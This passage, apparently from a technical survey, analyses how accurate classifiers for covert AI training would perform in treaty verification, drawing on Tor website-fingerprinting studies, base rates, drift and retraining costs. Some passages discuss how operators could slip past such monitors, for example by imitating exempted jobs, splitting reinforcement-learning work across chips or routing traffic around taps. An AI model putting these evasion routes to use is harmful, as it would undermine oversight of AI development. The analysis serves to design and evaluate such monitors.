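Take a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, which Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured for a classifier that judges 30-second windows of readings from AI chips. Suppose that a treaty monitor is exactly as accurate in use. For every million windows, it would produce the following flags:

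| Share of windows with covert training | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 494,500 | 15,300 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 98,900 | 27,540 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,890 | 30,294 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 989 | 30,569 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 30,597 | 0.3% |

The first row is close to the conditions of a typical laboratory test. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the verifier would have to investigate about 32 flags to find one real violation. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 3.13% to 3.17%. To reach 90% precision, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.011%, nearly 280 times lower than the published rate.

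The absolute number of false flags is a problem too. A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so a chip that did only permitted work would produce about 88 false flags a day. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would produce about 880,000. No inspectorate could follow up individual windows, so the monitor would have to combine evidence from many windows before raising an alarm.

### Windows, runs, cluster-days and site-years

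The base rate depends on what counts as one case. Suppose a treaty covers 200 sites, each with one cluster of 1,000 chips that runs 1,000 jobs a year. In one year, a single covert run uses 100 chips at one site for 30 days.

| Unit judged | Number in a year | Number with covert training | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second window on one chip | 210 billion | 8.6 million | 1 in 24,000 |
| Run (one job from start to finish) | 200,000 | 1 | 1 in 200,000 |
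| Cluster-day | 73,000 | 30 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Site-year | 200 | 1 | 1 in 200 |

All four base rates describe the same violation. A false-positive rate has to use the same unit as the base rate, so a rate measured per window doesn't apply directly to days or years. Axelsson called choosing the unit the "unit of analysis problem". He treated ten log records as one event to keep his calculation simple, and thought that different detectors and different kinds of intrusion probably needed different units.

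Shortening a recording can also raise the error rate itself. When Walsh and colleagues cut their HTTPS recordings from four minutes to 20 seconds, the false-positive rate at a recall of 0.5 rose from about 0.0003% to 0.011%. Short recordings let a monitor react quickly but may contain too little information to rule out similar activities.

For a treaty, the most useful figure is probably the number of false alarms per site per year, because it shows how much work the inspectors would have. Suppose a monitor judges the cluster at each of 200 sites once a day and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of innocent days. Over a year, or 73,000 cluster-days, it would raise 73 false alarms, an average of one per site about every 2.7 years. If the errors were spread randomly over sites and days, about 61 of the 200 sites would have at least one false alarm in a given year.

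The precision of this monitor depends on whether the verifier counts alarms or investigations. If the monitor catches the covert run on 27 of the 30 days, 27 of its 100 alarms are correct. But those 27 alarms all come from one site and would probably lead to a single investigation. If each of the 73 false alarms led to its own investigation, only one of the 74 investigations would find the covert run.

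To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's daily false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%, a test team would also need about 3,000 independent innocent cluster-days without a single false alarm. That is more than eight years of recording on one cluster, or 15 days on all 200. In 15 days, the team would learn little about the effects of seasonal changes or new kinds of work.

Most published tests are much smaller than this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that pace the monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms per chip each year.

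### Combining many windows

A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so the verifier can wait for evidence from more than one window. If the errors in different windows are independent, this greatly improves precision. Suppose the monitor from the earlier example raises an alarm only after flagging several windows in a row, and that covert training is present in either all or none of the windows in each group.

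| Windows in a row | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 3.06% | 3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 0.094% | 51% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 0.0029% | 97% |

Requiring three flags in a row reduces the false-positive rate to its cube and lowers recall by only two percentage points. Counting flags over a whole day could work better. A chip that did no covert training would collect about 88 flags a day, give or take ten or so, and a chip that spent one hour on covert training would collect about 203. With a threshold of 150 flags, the monitor would detect almost every such hour and raise a false alarm on fewer than one in 100 million chip-days without covert training.

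Combining cases also makes up for low recall. If a monitor has only a 40% chance of catching a covert run on any given day, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses a 30-day run every day is less than one in four million. A verifier could therefore use a strict threshold, as Wang did, and accept many misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Wang tried something similar on web users. An observer watched 1,000 page visits by each user and counted the flags to decide whether that user ever visited monitored pages. With the confidence check, the observer identified 63% of the users who made 0.2% of their visits to monitored pages, and 99% of those who made 1% of their visits to them. It wrongly accused no one. Without the check, the observer wrongly accused between 25% and 43% of innocent users, depending on how rare the monitored visits were.

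The calculations above assume that a classifier's errors are independent, but often they aren't. Walsh and colleagues point out that an observer who collects several flags on one user can't treat them as separate evidence, because they all come from the same trained model. If the model misclassifies a certain permitted workload as training, it will probably do so again in the next window and the next day.

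Suppose all the false flags come from one kind of permitted job, which takes up 3.06% of the permitted computing time and is misclassified in every window. A test that reported only the average would still give a false-positive rate of 3.06%. But on chips running only permitted jobs, three flags in a row would now be almost as common as one, so requiring three in a row would leave precision at about 3%. The daily threshold would also fail if each of these jobs occupied a chip all day. About 97% of the chips running only permitted jobs would get no flags, and the other 3% would be flagged in all 2,880 windows, so no threshold could separate that 3% from chips used for secret training.

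When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings of permitted work, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

A real monitor would probably make both random and persistent errors. Combining windows would remove nearly all the random ones, so the remaining false alarms would come from innocent cases that the classifier always wrongly flags. If these made up only 0.1% of innocent cases, and 1 in 1,000 cases were violations, precision could never exceed about 50%, however long the verifier watched. Misses can also persist, because an operator whose disguise works on the first day may go undetected for the whole run.

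An average false-positive rate is therefore not enough to predict how a monitor will perform over a year. Researchers would need to report the rate separately for each kind of permitted work, and say whether the false flags were scattered or came in long unbroken stretches. The verifier could inspect a job that was always falsely flagged and then exempt it, but the exemption would show the operator what a covert run should imitate.

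### When nobody knows the base rate

Wang could estimate r from browser histories. Axelsson had to guess his base rates but hoped later researchers would measure them. A treaty verifier is in a worse position, because operators conceal violations and the verifier can count only the ones it finds. Years without a confirmed case could mean either that nobody cheated or that the monitor missed every attempt.

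The parties would also disagree about the base rate. A government that distrusts its rival might think that one in ten of the rival's clusters is training in secret, while the rival might put the figure at one in 10,000. If they applied the published error rates to a flag on one of those clusters, the first government would calculate a 78% chance that the flag was right, and the rival would calculate 0.3%. A verifier who announced a single precision would be taking a side, because each calculation would be correct given its base rate.

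The monitor would also change the base rate. If it deterred most would-be violators and the share of windows with covert training fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, its precision would drop from 25% to 3%, even though the detector had not changed and the treaty was working better. If the verifier then stopped investigating flags because so few were real, the deterrent would weaken and violations could become more common again.

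Deterrence would also change which violations remained. Baker and colleagues assume that a rational operator who wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Some operators would move their training to chips that the verifier doesn't know about, which would lower the base rate of violations on monitored chips. Those who still cheated on monitored chips would mostly be operators who believed they could fool the classifier.

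The verifier can avoid having to state a base rate by reporting a likelihood ratio. This is recall divided by the false-positive rate, and it says how many times more likely a flag is if the window contains covert training than if it doesn't. For the published figures it is 98.9 / 3.06, or about 32. In terms of odds, meaning the probability of a violation divided by the probability of innocence, Bayes' rule becomes:

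odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Each government can multiply its own prior odds of a violation by 32 when it sees a flag. They will still disagree about whether a violation has happened, but they can agree on how much the flag should change their minds. The treaty could also set the required strength of evidence in advance. Someone who starts from a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and wants to be 90% sure needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 9,000. Three independent flags would give about 34,000, but three flags on a job that the classifier always misreads would give little more than one flag.

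With the published figures, an unflagged window divides the odds of a violation by about 88, so it would be stronger evidence against a violation than a flag would be for one.

A likelihood ratio depends on what the operator is running, though not on the base rate. If disguises cut recall to 50%, a flag would still multiply the odds by about 16, but an unflagged window would only halve them. On a cluster with twice as much permitted work that resembles training, the false-positive rate might double, which would halve the ratio for a flag. The verifier would therefore have to state the disguises and the mix of permitted work assumed in calculating the ratio, and the parties could still dispute whether those assumptions fit a particular site.

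## Re-tests that change the software, the place or the date

A detector's measured recall and false-positive rate hold only under conditions like those of the test. Several teams have studied how much the conditions matter by training website-fingerprinting classifiers in one setting and testing them after changing the browser, the network, the user's habits or the date.

### Changing one condition at a time

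Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, made more than 50 rounds of recordings through Tor, mostly of the home pages of the 100 most popular sites. To study each condition, they compared two sets of recordings that differed, as far as they could manage, only in that condition. They trained a classifier on the first set, then measured its accuracy on other recordings from that set and on the second set.

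The main classifier measured the similarity of two traces by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of cells into the other. It had 36 training traces for each page. Random guessing would have been right 1% of the time.

| Condition changed | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of Tor Browser | 3.5 | 3.5.2.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Version of Tor Browser | 3.5 | 2.4.7 | 76.4% | 16.3% |
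| Version of Tor Browser | 3.5.2.1 | 2.4.7 | 79.6% | 6.5% |
| Location | Singapore | New York | 76.4% | 68.5% |
| Location | Leuven | New York | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| Location | Leuven | Singapore | 67.0% | 9.3% |
| Open tabs | One page | Two pages, 0.5 seconds apart | 77.1% | 9.8% |
| Open tabs | One page | Two pages, 5 seconds apart | 77.1% | 8.2% |

The classifier also became less accurate as its training data aged. Tested on fresh recordings, it was almost always between 63% and 80% accurate. Its accuracy was less than 50% once the training data were nine days old, according to the slides for Juarez and colleagues' talk. The other four classifiers they tried lost accuracy in similar ways.

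The machines in New York and Singapore were in data centers owned by the same company, while the one in Leuven was on a university network. Juarez and colleagues think the two data centers had similar connections because both were close to the internet's main links. Distance does not explain the location results, since New York is much farther from Singapore than from Leuven.

The two-tab test was lenient because it counted the classifier as correct if it named either page. When the classifier had to name the page in the foreground, its accuracy halved. Loading the first page five seconds before the second left about 30% of the first page's trace undisturbed, but this didn't improve accuracy.

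The comparison of browser versions may exaggerate the effect of the software. Juarez and colleagues list the date, city and baseline accuracy of their recordings. The recordings whose accuracy matches the figures for versions 2.4.7 and 3.5.2.1 come from Leuven in early February and New York in late March. If those are the recordings they compared, the city changed along with the browser, and the training and test data were recorded seven weeks apart.

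In most of these tests, the traffic still contained enough information to identify the page. A classifier trained and tested on version 2.4.7 was right 62.7% of the time, so the low scores on that version came from the mismatch between training and test data.

Juarez and colleagues also replaced the list of popular home pages with pages that three real people had visited. Of the visits it could have labelled correctly, the classifier got 38 of 260 right for one person, 56 of 356 for another and 3 of 208 for the third. Half of the addresses in the full set of browsing logs were not home pages.

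Better classifiers have not removed this problem. In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks With Multiagent LLMs* (2025), several neural networks trained on scripted visits were more than 98% accurate when tested on scripted visits, but often less than 10% accurate when tested on visits by people.

### Perry's critique and Wang's reply

Mike Perry, a Tor developer, had raised similar doubts in 2013 in the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*. He ran no new experiments but pointed out that a single page has at least eight common traffic patterns, depending on whether the browser has cached parts of the page, runs JavaScript and blocks advertisements. Each combination loads different files, so an attacker who has recorded only one has only part of the page's fingerprint.

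Perry worried even more about false positives. At a rate of 0.2%, which he called typical of the research, 18% of innocent users would trigger at least one false alarm within 100 page loads, and 86.5% within 1,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but Perry also argued that a page resembling the target will trigger a false alarm on every visit.

Tao Wang, who later proposed r-precision, replied in the comments. He wrote that Tor Browser gives its users nearly identical settings and keeps no cache on disk, so most of the eight patterns would rarely occur. He also wrote that if an attacker knew when a blog post appeared and had the traffic of 1,000 suspects from that moment, the classifier would probably flag the author and about two other people. Perry conceded that such prior knowledge helps, but considered the case very narrow.

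A treaty could apply Wang's first argument by requiring operators to run declared work on a few approved software versions, which would leave the verifier fewer patterns to learn. The requirement would not constrain an operator that was already breaking the agreement.

### How newer attacks age

The neural networks developed since 2014 go out of date much more slowly than the classifiers Juarez and colleagues used. *Beyond a Single Perspective* used traffic from 102 websites, recorded on seven dates between March 2024 and July 2025. It trained 11 attacks on the first day's traffic and tested them on a mixture of traces from the later dates. It also used other datasets to test the attacks against defences, on overlapping page loads, on partly loaded pages, in an open world, and with very little new training data.

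The table shows five of the attacks. Robust Fingerprinting counts the packets in each direction in short, fixed time slots. ARES has a separate model for each website, so it can identify several sites at once. Holmes aims to recognise a page before it has finished loading. Var-CNN combines the results of two neural networks, one for packet directions and one for packet times. The figures in the table are accuracies, except in the column for several tabs, which gives precision.

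| Attack | Traffic with defences | Later dates, no retraining | Several tabs | First 20% of loading time | Day 480, after retraining on ten traces per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fingerprinting | 95.8% | 69.1% | 3.4% | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| ARES | 95.3% | 66.0% | 64.4% | 2.7% | 61.3% |
| Holmes | 94.6% | 64.6% | 19.4% | 51.3% | 44.7% |
| Var-CNN | 90.1% | 61.9% | 41.1% | 12.3% | 54.1% |
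| Deep Fingerprinting | 70.4% | 52.5% | 32.6% | 12.9% | 43.2% |

No attack did well in every test. Robust Fingerprinting performed best against defences and with old training data, but with several tabs open it did no better than chance. Only ARES had precision above 50% with several tabs open, but it failed almost completely when given just the first fifth of a page load. In the open world, precision was between 24.0% and 50.3% even with equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits. The results for later dates have no first-day baseline, so they show how accurate the attacks were with old training data but not how much accuracy each had lost.

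A classifier that holds up well over time may also fail on a new network. Shadbeh and colleagues found that Robust Fingerprinting lost the least accuracy over six months but failed almost completely when they trained it in Australia and tested it in Canada. Deep Fingerprinting lost hardly any accuracy between the two countries.

### A change of place that accuracy did not reveal

Anyone who checked the accuracy in the tests by Juarez and colleagues would have noticed a problem. Walsh and colleagues found a failure that was much harder to notice. They used recordings of the same 60 videos streamed to ten Amazon data centers around the world, trained a separate model for each location, and tested every model on recordings from all ten.

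Over ordinary HTTPS connections, closed-world accuracy was above 99% for every pair of locations. The models were then tested on a large set of unmonitored videos, all recorded on the US West Coast. At a recall of 0.5, seven of the nine models from elsewhere had more than twice the false-positive rate of the local model. The rate was about 20 times the local model's for the models from Frankfurt and the United Arab Emirates, and 50 times for the one from South Africa.

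Suppose a detector has 90% precision in its original setting, or nine correct flags for every false one. If its false-positive rate rises 50-fold and its recall stays the same, it will raise 50 false flags for every nine correct ones, and its precision will fall to about 15%. A closed-world test could not reveal this drop, because it contains no unmonitored videos for the model to flag wrongly.

A new location can change the data as well as the timing, because a video player downloads lower-quality segments when the connection is slow. But Walsh and colleagues found no good explanation for why models did worse in some locations than in others. The model from Singapore did as well as the local one on HTTPS traffic, but its false-positive rate on Tor traffic was 25 times as high. Closed-world accuracy over Tor also fell by up to 30% for some pairs of locations.

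A treaty verifier who trained a detector on one test cluster and installed it at 200 sites would face the same risk. To check for it, the verifier would need recordings of permitted work from many of those sites, including kinds of work that were not in the training data.

### Data drift and concept drift

Write X for what the monitor observes in a window and y for what the window really contains, either covert training or permitted work. The probability of a particular combination of the two is:

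P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

P(X) describes how common each traffic pattern is. P(y | X) is the probability that a window with a given pattern contains covert training rather than permitted work. Cui and colleagues define data drift as a change in P(X) that leaves P(y | X) unchanged. In concept drift, P(y | X) changes, so the same pattern becomes more or less likely to contain covert training.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 windows on a cluster show heavy traffic, and that 80 of those 100 contain covert training. In data drift, the number of heavy windows might rise to 300, but the share of them that contain covert training would still be 80%, or 240 windows. In concept drift, the number might stay at 100 but only 30 would contain covert training, because some permitted work now produces heavy traffic too. A verifier who counted heavy windows would notice the first change but not the second.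 *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls concept drift harder to observe and more damaging for this reason.

The terms for drift vary between papers. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) uses "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) and "real drift" for a change in P(y | X). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in P(X, y) and notes that the two changes often occur together.

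Juarez and colleagues give the example of Google's German home page, which produced noticeably more traffic when it carried a special drawing for Valentine's Day. If no other page produced traces of that size, the classifier had no examples of them, which is data drift. If another page already did, traces that used to come only from that page could now also come from Google's, which is concept drift.

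A change in the base rate is also concept drift, even if every kind of work looks the same as before, because it changes how likely a given pattern is to indicate a violation.

### What retraining costs

The usual remedy for drift is to record and label new examples, then retrain the classifier. Sometimes a few examples are enough. Cui and colleagues describe an attack called APWF, which its developers adjusted with a small number of new labelled traces. It was then 92.4% accurate on traffic recorded 56 days after its training data, only 4% worse than on fresh traffic.

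Other results are less encouraging. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, ten new traces per site brought Robust Fingerprinting to 81.3% on day 270 but left another attack, NetCLR, at 22.1%. Accuracy also varied by dataset. In *SCSM* (2026), Deep Fingerprinting, trained on only ten labelled traces per site, was 82.4% accurate on one collection of Tor traffic but between 30.5% and 43.5% accurate on three others.

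Juarez and colleagues wrote down a simple model of the cost. An attacker who monitors n pages, each with m versions that differ enough to confuse the classifier, and who wants i examples of each version, has to make D recordings:

D = n × m × i

If the pages change every d days, the attacker must do a full update every d days to keep the classifier working.

With 100 pages, Perry's eight versions and 36 examples, D is 28,800. At 20 seconds per visit, one computer would need almost seven days to make the recordings. If they were useful for only ten days, it would have to start again about three days after finishing. For 1,000 pages it would need 67 days, so most of the recordings would be out of date before it finished. The attacker could use more computers, and newer classifiers need updating less often, but the work still grows with every setting that affects the traffic.

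The same formula applies to a treaty verifier, whose examples are much more expensive. As an invented example, suppose the verifier wants to cover five model designs, four ways of splitting a model over chips, three versions of the communication software and three generations of chips. Running each of the 180 combinations five times, for ten hours each time, would take 9,000 hours, or more than a year on a single test cluster. The verifier could skip combinations that produce similar traffic, but would first have to find out which ones do.

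Labelled examples are also hard to get, because the verifier has to produce them by imitating covert runs on a test cluster. If operators move to newer chips before the test cluster does, the imitations will be out of date.

### What would drift in an AI cluster

AI chips exchange data through standard operations called collectives, which a communication library carries out. In AllReduce, every chip contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists. In AllGather, every chip receives a copy of every other chip's data.

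In *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2025) modified NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, to log these operations on four servers with eight chips each. They varied the model, the number of servers and how they split the work. Traffic differed between types of training but was similar among models of the same type, such as language models.

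In one reported case, 16 chips served the language model DeepSeek V3, and answering just eight queries took more than 600,000 AllReduce operations and about 3,000 AllGather operations. AllReduce also dominated in training, so a monitor that treated frequent AllReduce operations as a sign of training would wrongly flag this service.

Gupta and colleagues found that the transfers were much larger in training than in serving, because training sends parameter updates and serving sends only intermediate results. A monitor could use that difference, but the size and timing of the transfers depend on choices that operators change for ordinary reasons.

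An operator that changed the number format of its gradients from 16 bits per number to 8 to save time would also halve the signal.

Another is how the operator splits the model. To save memory, an operator can store only a slice of the parameters on each chip. The chips must then collect the missing slices whenever they need them, so the one large exchange of gradients per step becomes many smaller exchanges spread over the whole step.

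A library update can change a job's traffic even if the job stays the same. For an AllReduce among k chips, the library can arrange the chips in a ring, where each chip sends 1/k of its list to its neighbour in each of 2(k − 1) rounds, or 30 rounds for 16 chips. It can also arrange them in a tree, which needs fewer rounds and connects different pairs of chips. If a new version of the library switched from one layout to the other, the timing of the traffic and the load on each link would change.

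New model designs can make permitted work look more like training. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few parts of the network, called experts, process each token. When the experts are on different chips, the chips must exchange tokens during both training and serving. A verifier whose examples of serving all came from older designs might mistake this serving traffic for training.

New chips change the speed and route of the traffic. If a training step that took six seconds takes three on faster chips, a detector tuned to a six-second rhythm may miss the training. If a new rack connects 72 chips internally, a 64-chip job that used to cross eight servers can run inside a single rack, and a tap between racks will record none of its traffic. A classifier may also need retraining just because the chip model changes.

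Some of these changes would happen at every site within months of a software release, so the errors they cause would not be independent. A monitor with a low average false-positive rate could still raise false alarms at many sites in the same week. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that workload classifiers become less accurate when an operator distributes training across several cloud providers.

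### When the meaning of "training" changes

New recordings can correct for new software or chips as long as everyone agrees on the labels, but the labels can change too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise that threshold to 10²⁶. Making the same change to a treaty's limit would cause concept drift, because a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would go from forbidden to permitted while its traffic stayed exactly the same.

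Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because a run alternates between generating answers, which resembles serving, and updating the model. If a treaty counted only the updates as training, an operator could use most of a run's computing power for work that did not count. If it counted the whole run, most of the windows the monitor was supposed to flag would look like serving.

Suppose a reinforcement-learning run spends 80% of its time generating answers and 20% updating the model. If a detector with the 98.9% recall and 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured flagged generation as often as any other serving, it would flag about 22% of the run's windows (0.2 × 98.9% + 0.8 × 3.06%). If the treaty counted the whole run as training, the detector's recall would therefore be about 22%, even though it still flagged 98.9% of the update windows.

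Combining windows would be harder as well. If each update phase lasted one minute, three consecutive 30-second windows could never consist entirely of updates, so a rule requiring three flags in a row would miss most of the run. An operator could also generate the answers on one group of chips and update the model on another. The first group would look like an ordinary service that loads a new version of its model unusually often.

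Some heavy use of a finished model resembles permitted work even more closely. An operator might have a large model write millions of solutions to mathematics problems and later train another model on them. The traffic during the writing could be the same as if a customer had ordered the solutions. Whether the work is part of a training run depends on what the operator does with the text afterwards.

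Retraining the classifier can't solve this, because the same traffic would need two different labels. If half of the windows with the same pattern come from covert runs and half from permitted services, no classifier that sees only the traffic can be right about more than half of them. The parties would have to decide whether such work counts towards the limit, and the verifier would need evidence other than the traffic, such as the operator's records of where the generated text went.

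## Tests on genuine traffic

Most of the tests described so far used traffic that the researchers generated themselves, because they needed to know the right answer for every trace. Real users' traffic doesn't come with those answers, and only a few teams have found ways to test on it.

### Why the labels are missing

Each Tor relay can identify only its neighbours. An observer on the user's side therefore can't see which site the traffic goes to, and the exit relay, which contacts the site, can't see the user. This separation protects users, but it also stops researchers from checking a classifier's predictions on traffic collected on the user's side.

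Privacy is the other obstacle, because stored traces of real traffic and their destinations could help someone identify Tor users. Researchers therefore have to limit what they record and how long they keep it.

### Labels from the exit relay

Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, took their labels from a Tor exit relay, which anyone may run. Tor Browser opens a new circuit, or path through three relays, for each site, and the exit relay must look up the site's address before connecting. The first lookup on a circuit therefore reveals the site's domain but not the page.

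Their classifier converted each trace into a list of numbers, designed so that traces from the same site had similar lists, and kept one average list per site. It labelled each new trace with the site whose average was nearest. Because the classifier needed only the averages, the team could discard each trace within seconds. They also replaced the domains with codes and destroyed the models afterwards, so nobody can re-analyse their data.

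In one week of July 2020, the relay handled 3.9 million traces from 671,149 sites. The classifier predicted the label of each trace before training on it. Its accuracy was above 95% when it monitored five popular sites, below 80% with 25, and about 60% with 100.

These are averages, and accuracy varied widely between sites. On a second list, which included less popular sites, accuracy was also about 60%, but the classifier missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites it encountered. One site with over 15,000 visits, possibly Tor Browser's update check, was so easy to recognise that it raised the average for the whole list. A treaty detector could likewise score highly because one common job is easy to recognise.

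In April 2021, Cherubin and colleagues compared classifiers trained on crawled traffic with classifiers trained on genuine traffic. They measured average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. On the set of five sites where the classifiers did best, average precision on genuine visits was 0.03 after training on crawled traffic and 0.52 after training on genuine traffic. Adding crawled traces to the genuine training data made no difference. The choice of sites mattered just as much, since the classifier trained on genuine traffic scored only 0.02 on some other sets of five.

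Most of these results come from training and testing at the exit relay, where a real attacker would not need to guess the site. To estimate how much accuracy would be lost at the entry relay, the team crawled sites through its own entry and exit relays. With 50 sites, a classifier trained on exit traffic was 76.2% accurate at the exit and 65.1% accurate at the entry.

### Thirteen weeks of Tor traffic

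*A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) describes GTT23, a dataset of traces labelled from the same source but kept for other researchers. The team ran eight exit relays for 13 weeks in 2023 and recorded 13.9 million circuits to 1.1 million domains. To protect users, the relays ignored at least 80% of circuits at random, and the team replaced each domain with a code that nobody can reverse.

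Much of the recorded traffic did not resemble a page load. Half of the circuits carried 25 cells or fewer, enough for about 10 kilobytes of content, while more than 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes. About 80% of the domains appeared only once.

Jansen and colleagues also surveyed 28 earlier datasets, published since 2008. All contained only web traffic, nearly always from automated browsers and mostly from popular pages, and none had realistic base rates. The researchers compared GTT23 with two of the more varied crawled datasets, using only sites with enough long traces. The median site accounted for about 1 in 2,000 traces in GTT23, but 1 in 100 and 1 in 250 in the crawled datasets. Traces from the same site also varied more in length in GTT23, which probably makes them harder to classify.

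Cui and colleagues point out that GTT23 doesn't help researchers divide continuous traffic into page visits, and that an observer at the exit relay can't identify which visits came from the same user. GTT23 suits research on Tor users in general better than research on an attack against one person.

The traces were also recorded at the opposite end of the circuit from an attacker at the entry. *CELLSHIFT* (Jansen 2026) corrects for this by estimating each circuit's delay from the recorded times and moving every cell to the time the entry relay would have handled it. Jansen then trained Deep Fingerprinting separately for each of 200 popular sites on one week of traffic and tested it on the following weeks at the natural base rates. He repeated this for a second period, for a total of 380 usable classifiers for each training method.

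Classifiers trained directly on exit traces had a median recall of 0.22 and a median precision of 0.30. Training on traces adjusted for position and for a range of network delays raised median recall to 0.66 but lowered median precision to 0.21. When the threshold was set as strictly as possible while keeping recall at 0.2 or more, median precision was 0.49. For a typical site, then, about half of the flags would be wrong even if the observer accepted missing four visits in five.

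### Real background traffic at an entry relay

The strongest evidence that the attacks work on real traffic comes from Shadbeh and colleagues, who observed the entry side directly. They ran an entry relay in Canada for more than a year before they began recording. The background traffic came from strangers who happened to connect through it. The team stored no addresses and did not try to work out which sites anyone was visiting.

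To generate the traffic to be detected, they had computers in Canada, Australia and Britain visit 103 chosen pages through the relay, at least 200 times each. The pages came from sites ranked just below the 10,000 most popular, so that a stranger was unlikely to visit one by chance. The team assumed that none of the strangers' traces were visits to monitored pages, though they estimated that at most 1 in 10,000 was. If the classifier caught such a visit, it would count as a false positive and make the attack look less accurate than it was.

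Later they collected a second set of recordings, with 112 pages. The two sets together contain 805,107 traces, 111,557 of them from real users.

Deep Fingerprinting, trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada, reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 with ten background traces for every monitored one, a base rate of 9%. The background traffic for training and testing was collected a month apart. On its original laboratory data, at the same base rate, the classifier had a precision of 0.951 and a recall of 0.940. Using real users' traffic as the background and changing the country barely affected its accuracy, though sceptics had expected the variety of real traffic to cause far more false alarms than a crawled background.

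Unlike someone listening on the line, an entry relay can tell a user's circuits apart and so separate pages that load at the same time. When the team removed this advantage, precision was still 0.936 and recall 0.905. However, they took the start and end of each monitored page load from their own computers' logs, which a listener would not have.

The attack needed little training data. With 70 examples per page, it caught 90% of monitored visits at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Increasing the background training set from 2,000 traces to 20,000 cut the false-positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.2% at a recall of 90%. This is useful for a treaty verifier, who could collect far more permitted traffic than examples of violations.

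The classifiers also stood up to drift better than those tested in 2014, though not without losses. The team trained them on traffic from one month and tested them two and six months later, from the same place and at the same 9% base rate:

| Classifier | Precision at start | After 2 months | After 6 months | Recall at start | After 2 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.985 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
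| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.989 | 0.941 | 0.857 | 0.955 | 0.875 | 0.673 |

After six months, most flags were still correct, but a third or more of the monitored visits went undetected. Robust Fingerprinting's false-positive rate had risen by about 0.8 percentage points from near zero. That increase has little effect on precision at a 9% base rate, but if only 1 trace in 1,000 were a monitored visit, precision would fall below 10%.

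Traffic splitting reduced accuracy more than the passage of time did. A newer Tor feature called Conflux sends parts of one page load over two circuits with different entry relays, mainly to avoid congestion. In about 65% of the monitored traces, the team's relay carried less than half of the page. Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell to 0.287 and its precision to 0.558 in the test from Australia to Canada.

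Conflux prefers the faster circuit, however, so an attacker with a fast relay sees more of the traffic. When the team slowed the competing relays by 128 milliseconds, Robust Fingerprinting's recall rose from 0.522 to 0.881 at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Someone listening on the user's own line sees all the traffic on both circuits. For a treaty verifier, the equivalent would be to tap every link between the monitored machines, since a detector trained on complete traffic could fail if a tap covered only one of two routes.

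### The same detector where visits are rarer

The precision of 0.956 is r-precision at r = 10, so it counts visits assigned to the wrong monitored page separately from background traces flagged by mistake. Shadbeh and colleagues also give the precision at r = 1, which is 0.987. With F for the false-positive rate and W for the share of monitored visits assigned to the wrong page, the two figures and the recall of 0.922 give two equations:

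W + F = 0.922 × (1/0.987 − 1) ≈ 0.0121

W + 10F = 0.922 × (1/0.956 − 1) ≈ 0.0424

Subtracting the first from the second gives F ≈ 0.34% and W ≈ 0.9%. Treating every error as a false positive would instead give a rate of 0.42%, which would make the attack look somewhat worse at low base rates.

The first row of the table applies these rates to rarer visits. The second row uses the threshold that gave 90% recall with 20,000 background traces for training. The third row uses the strictest threshold the team tried, which had a false-positive rate of 0.05%. At that threshold, more than 71% of the monitored pages had an error rate below 25%, so the row uses an assumed overall recall of 75%.

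| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 11 | Precision at 1 in 100 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.922 | 0.34% | 96% | 73% | 21% |
| 0.90 | about 0.2% | 97% | about 80% | about 30% |
| 0.75 (assumed) | 0.05% | 99% | 94% | 60% |

At 1 in 1,000, the published setting would produce nearly four wrong flags for every correct one. Most flags from the strict setting would still be correct, which is much better than the sceptics' argument implies.

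The strict setting is also close to the limit of what this method can measure. If 1 in 10,000 of the strangers' traces were monitored visits, they could account for up to a fifth of the apparent false positives. The base rates in the table refer only to traces that passed the team's filters. The team discarded circuits with fewer than 200 cells, which could not have held any of the monitored pages, and kept about 1% of all circuits in the first set of recordings.

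### Why the results differ

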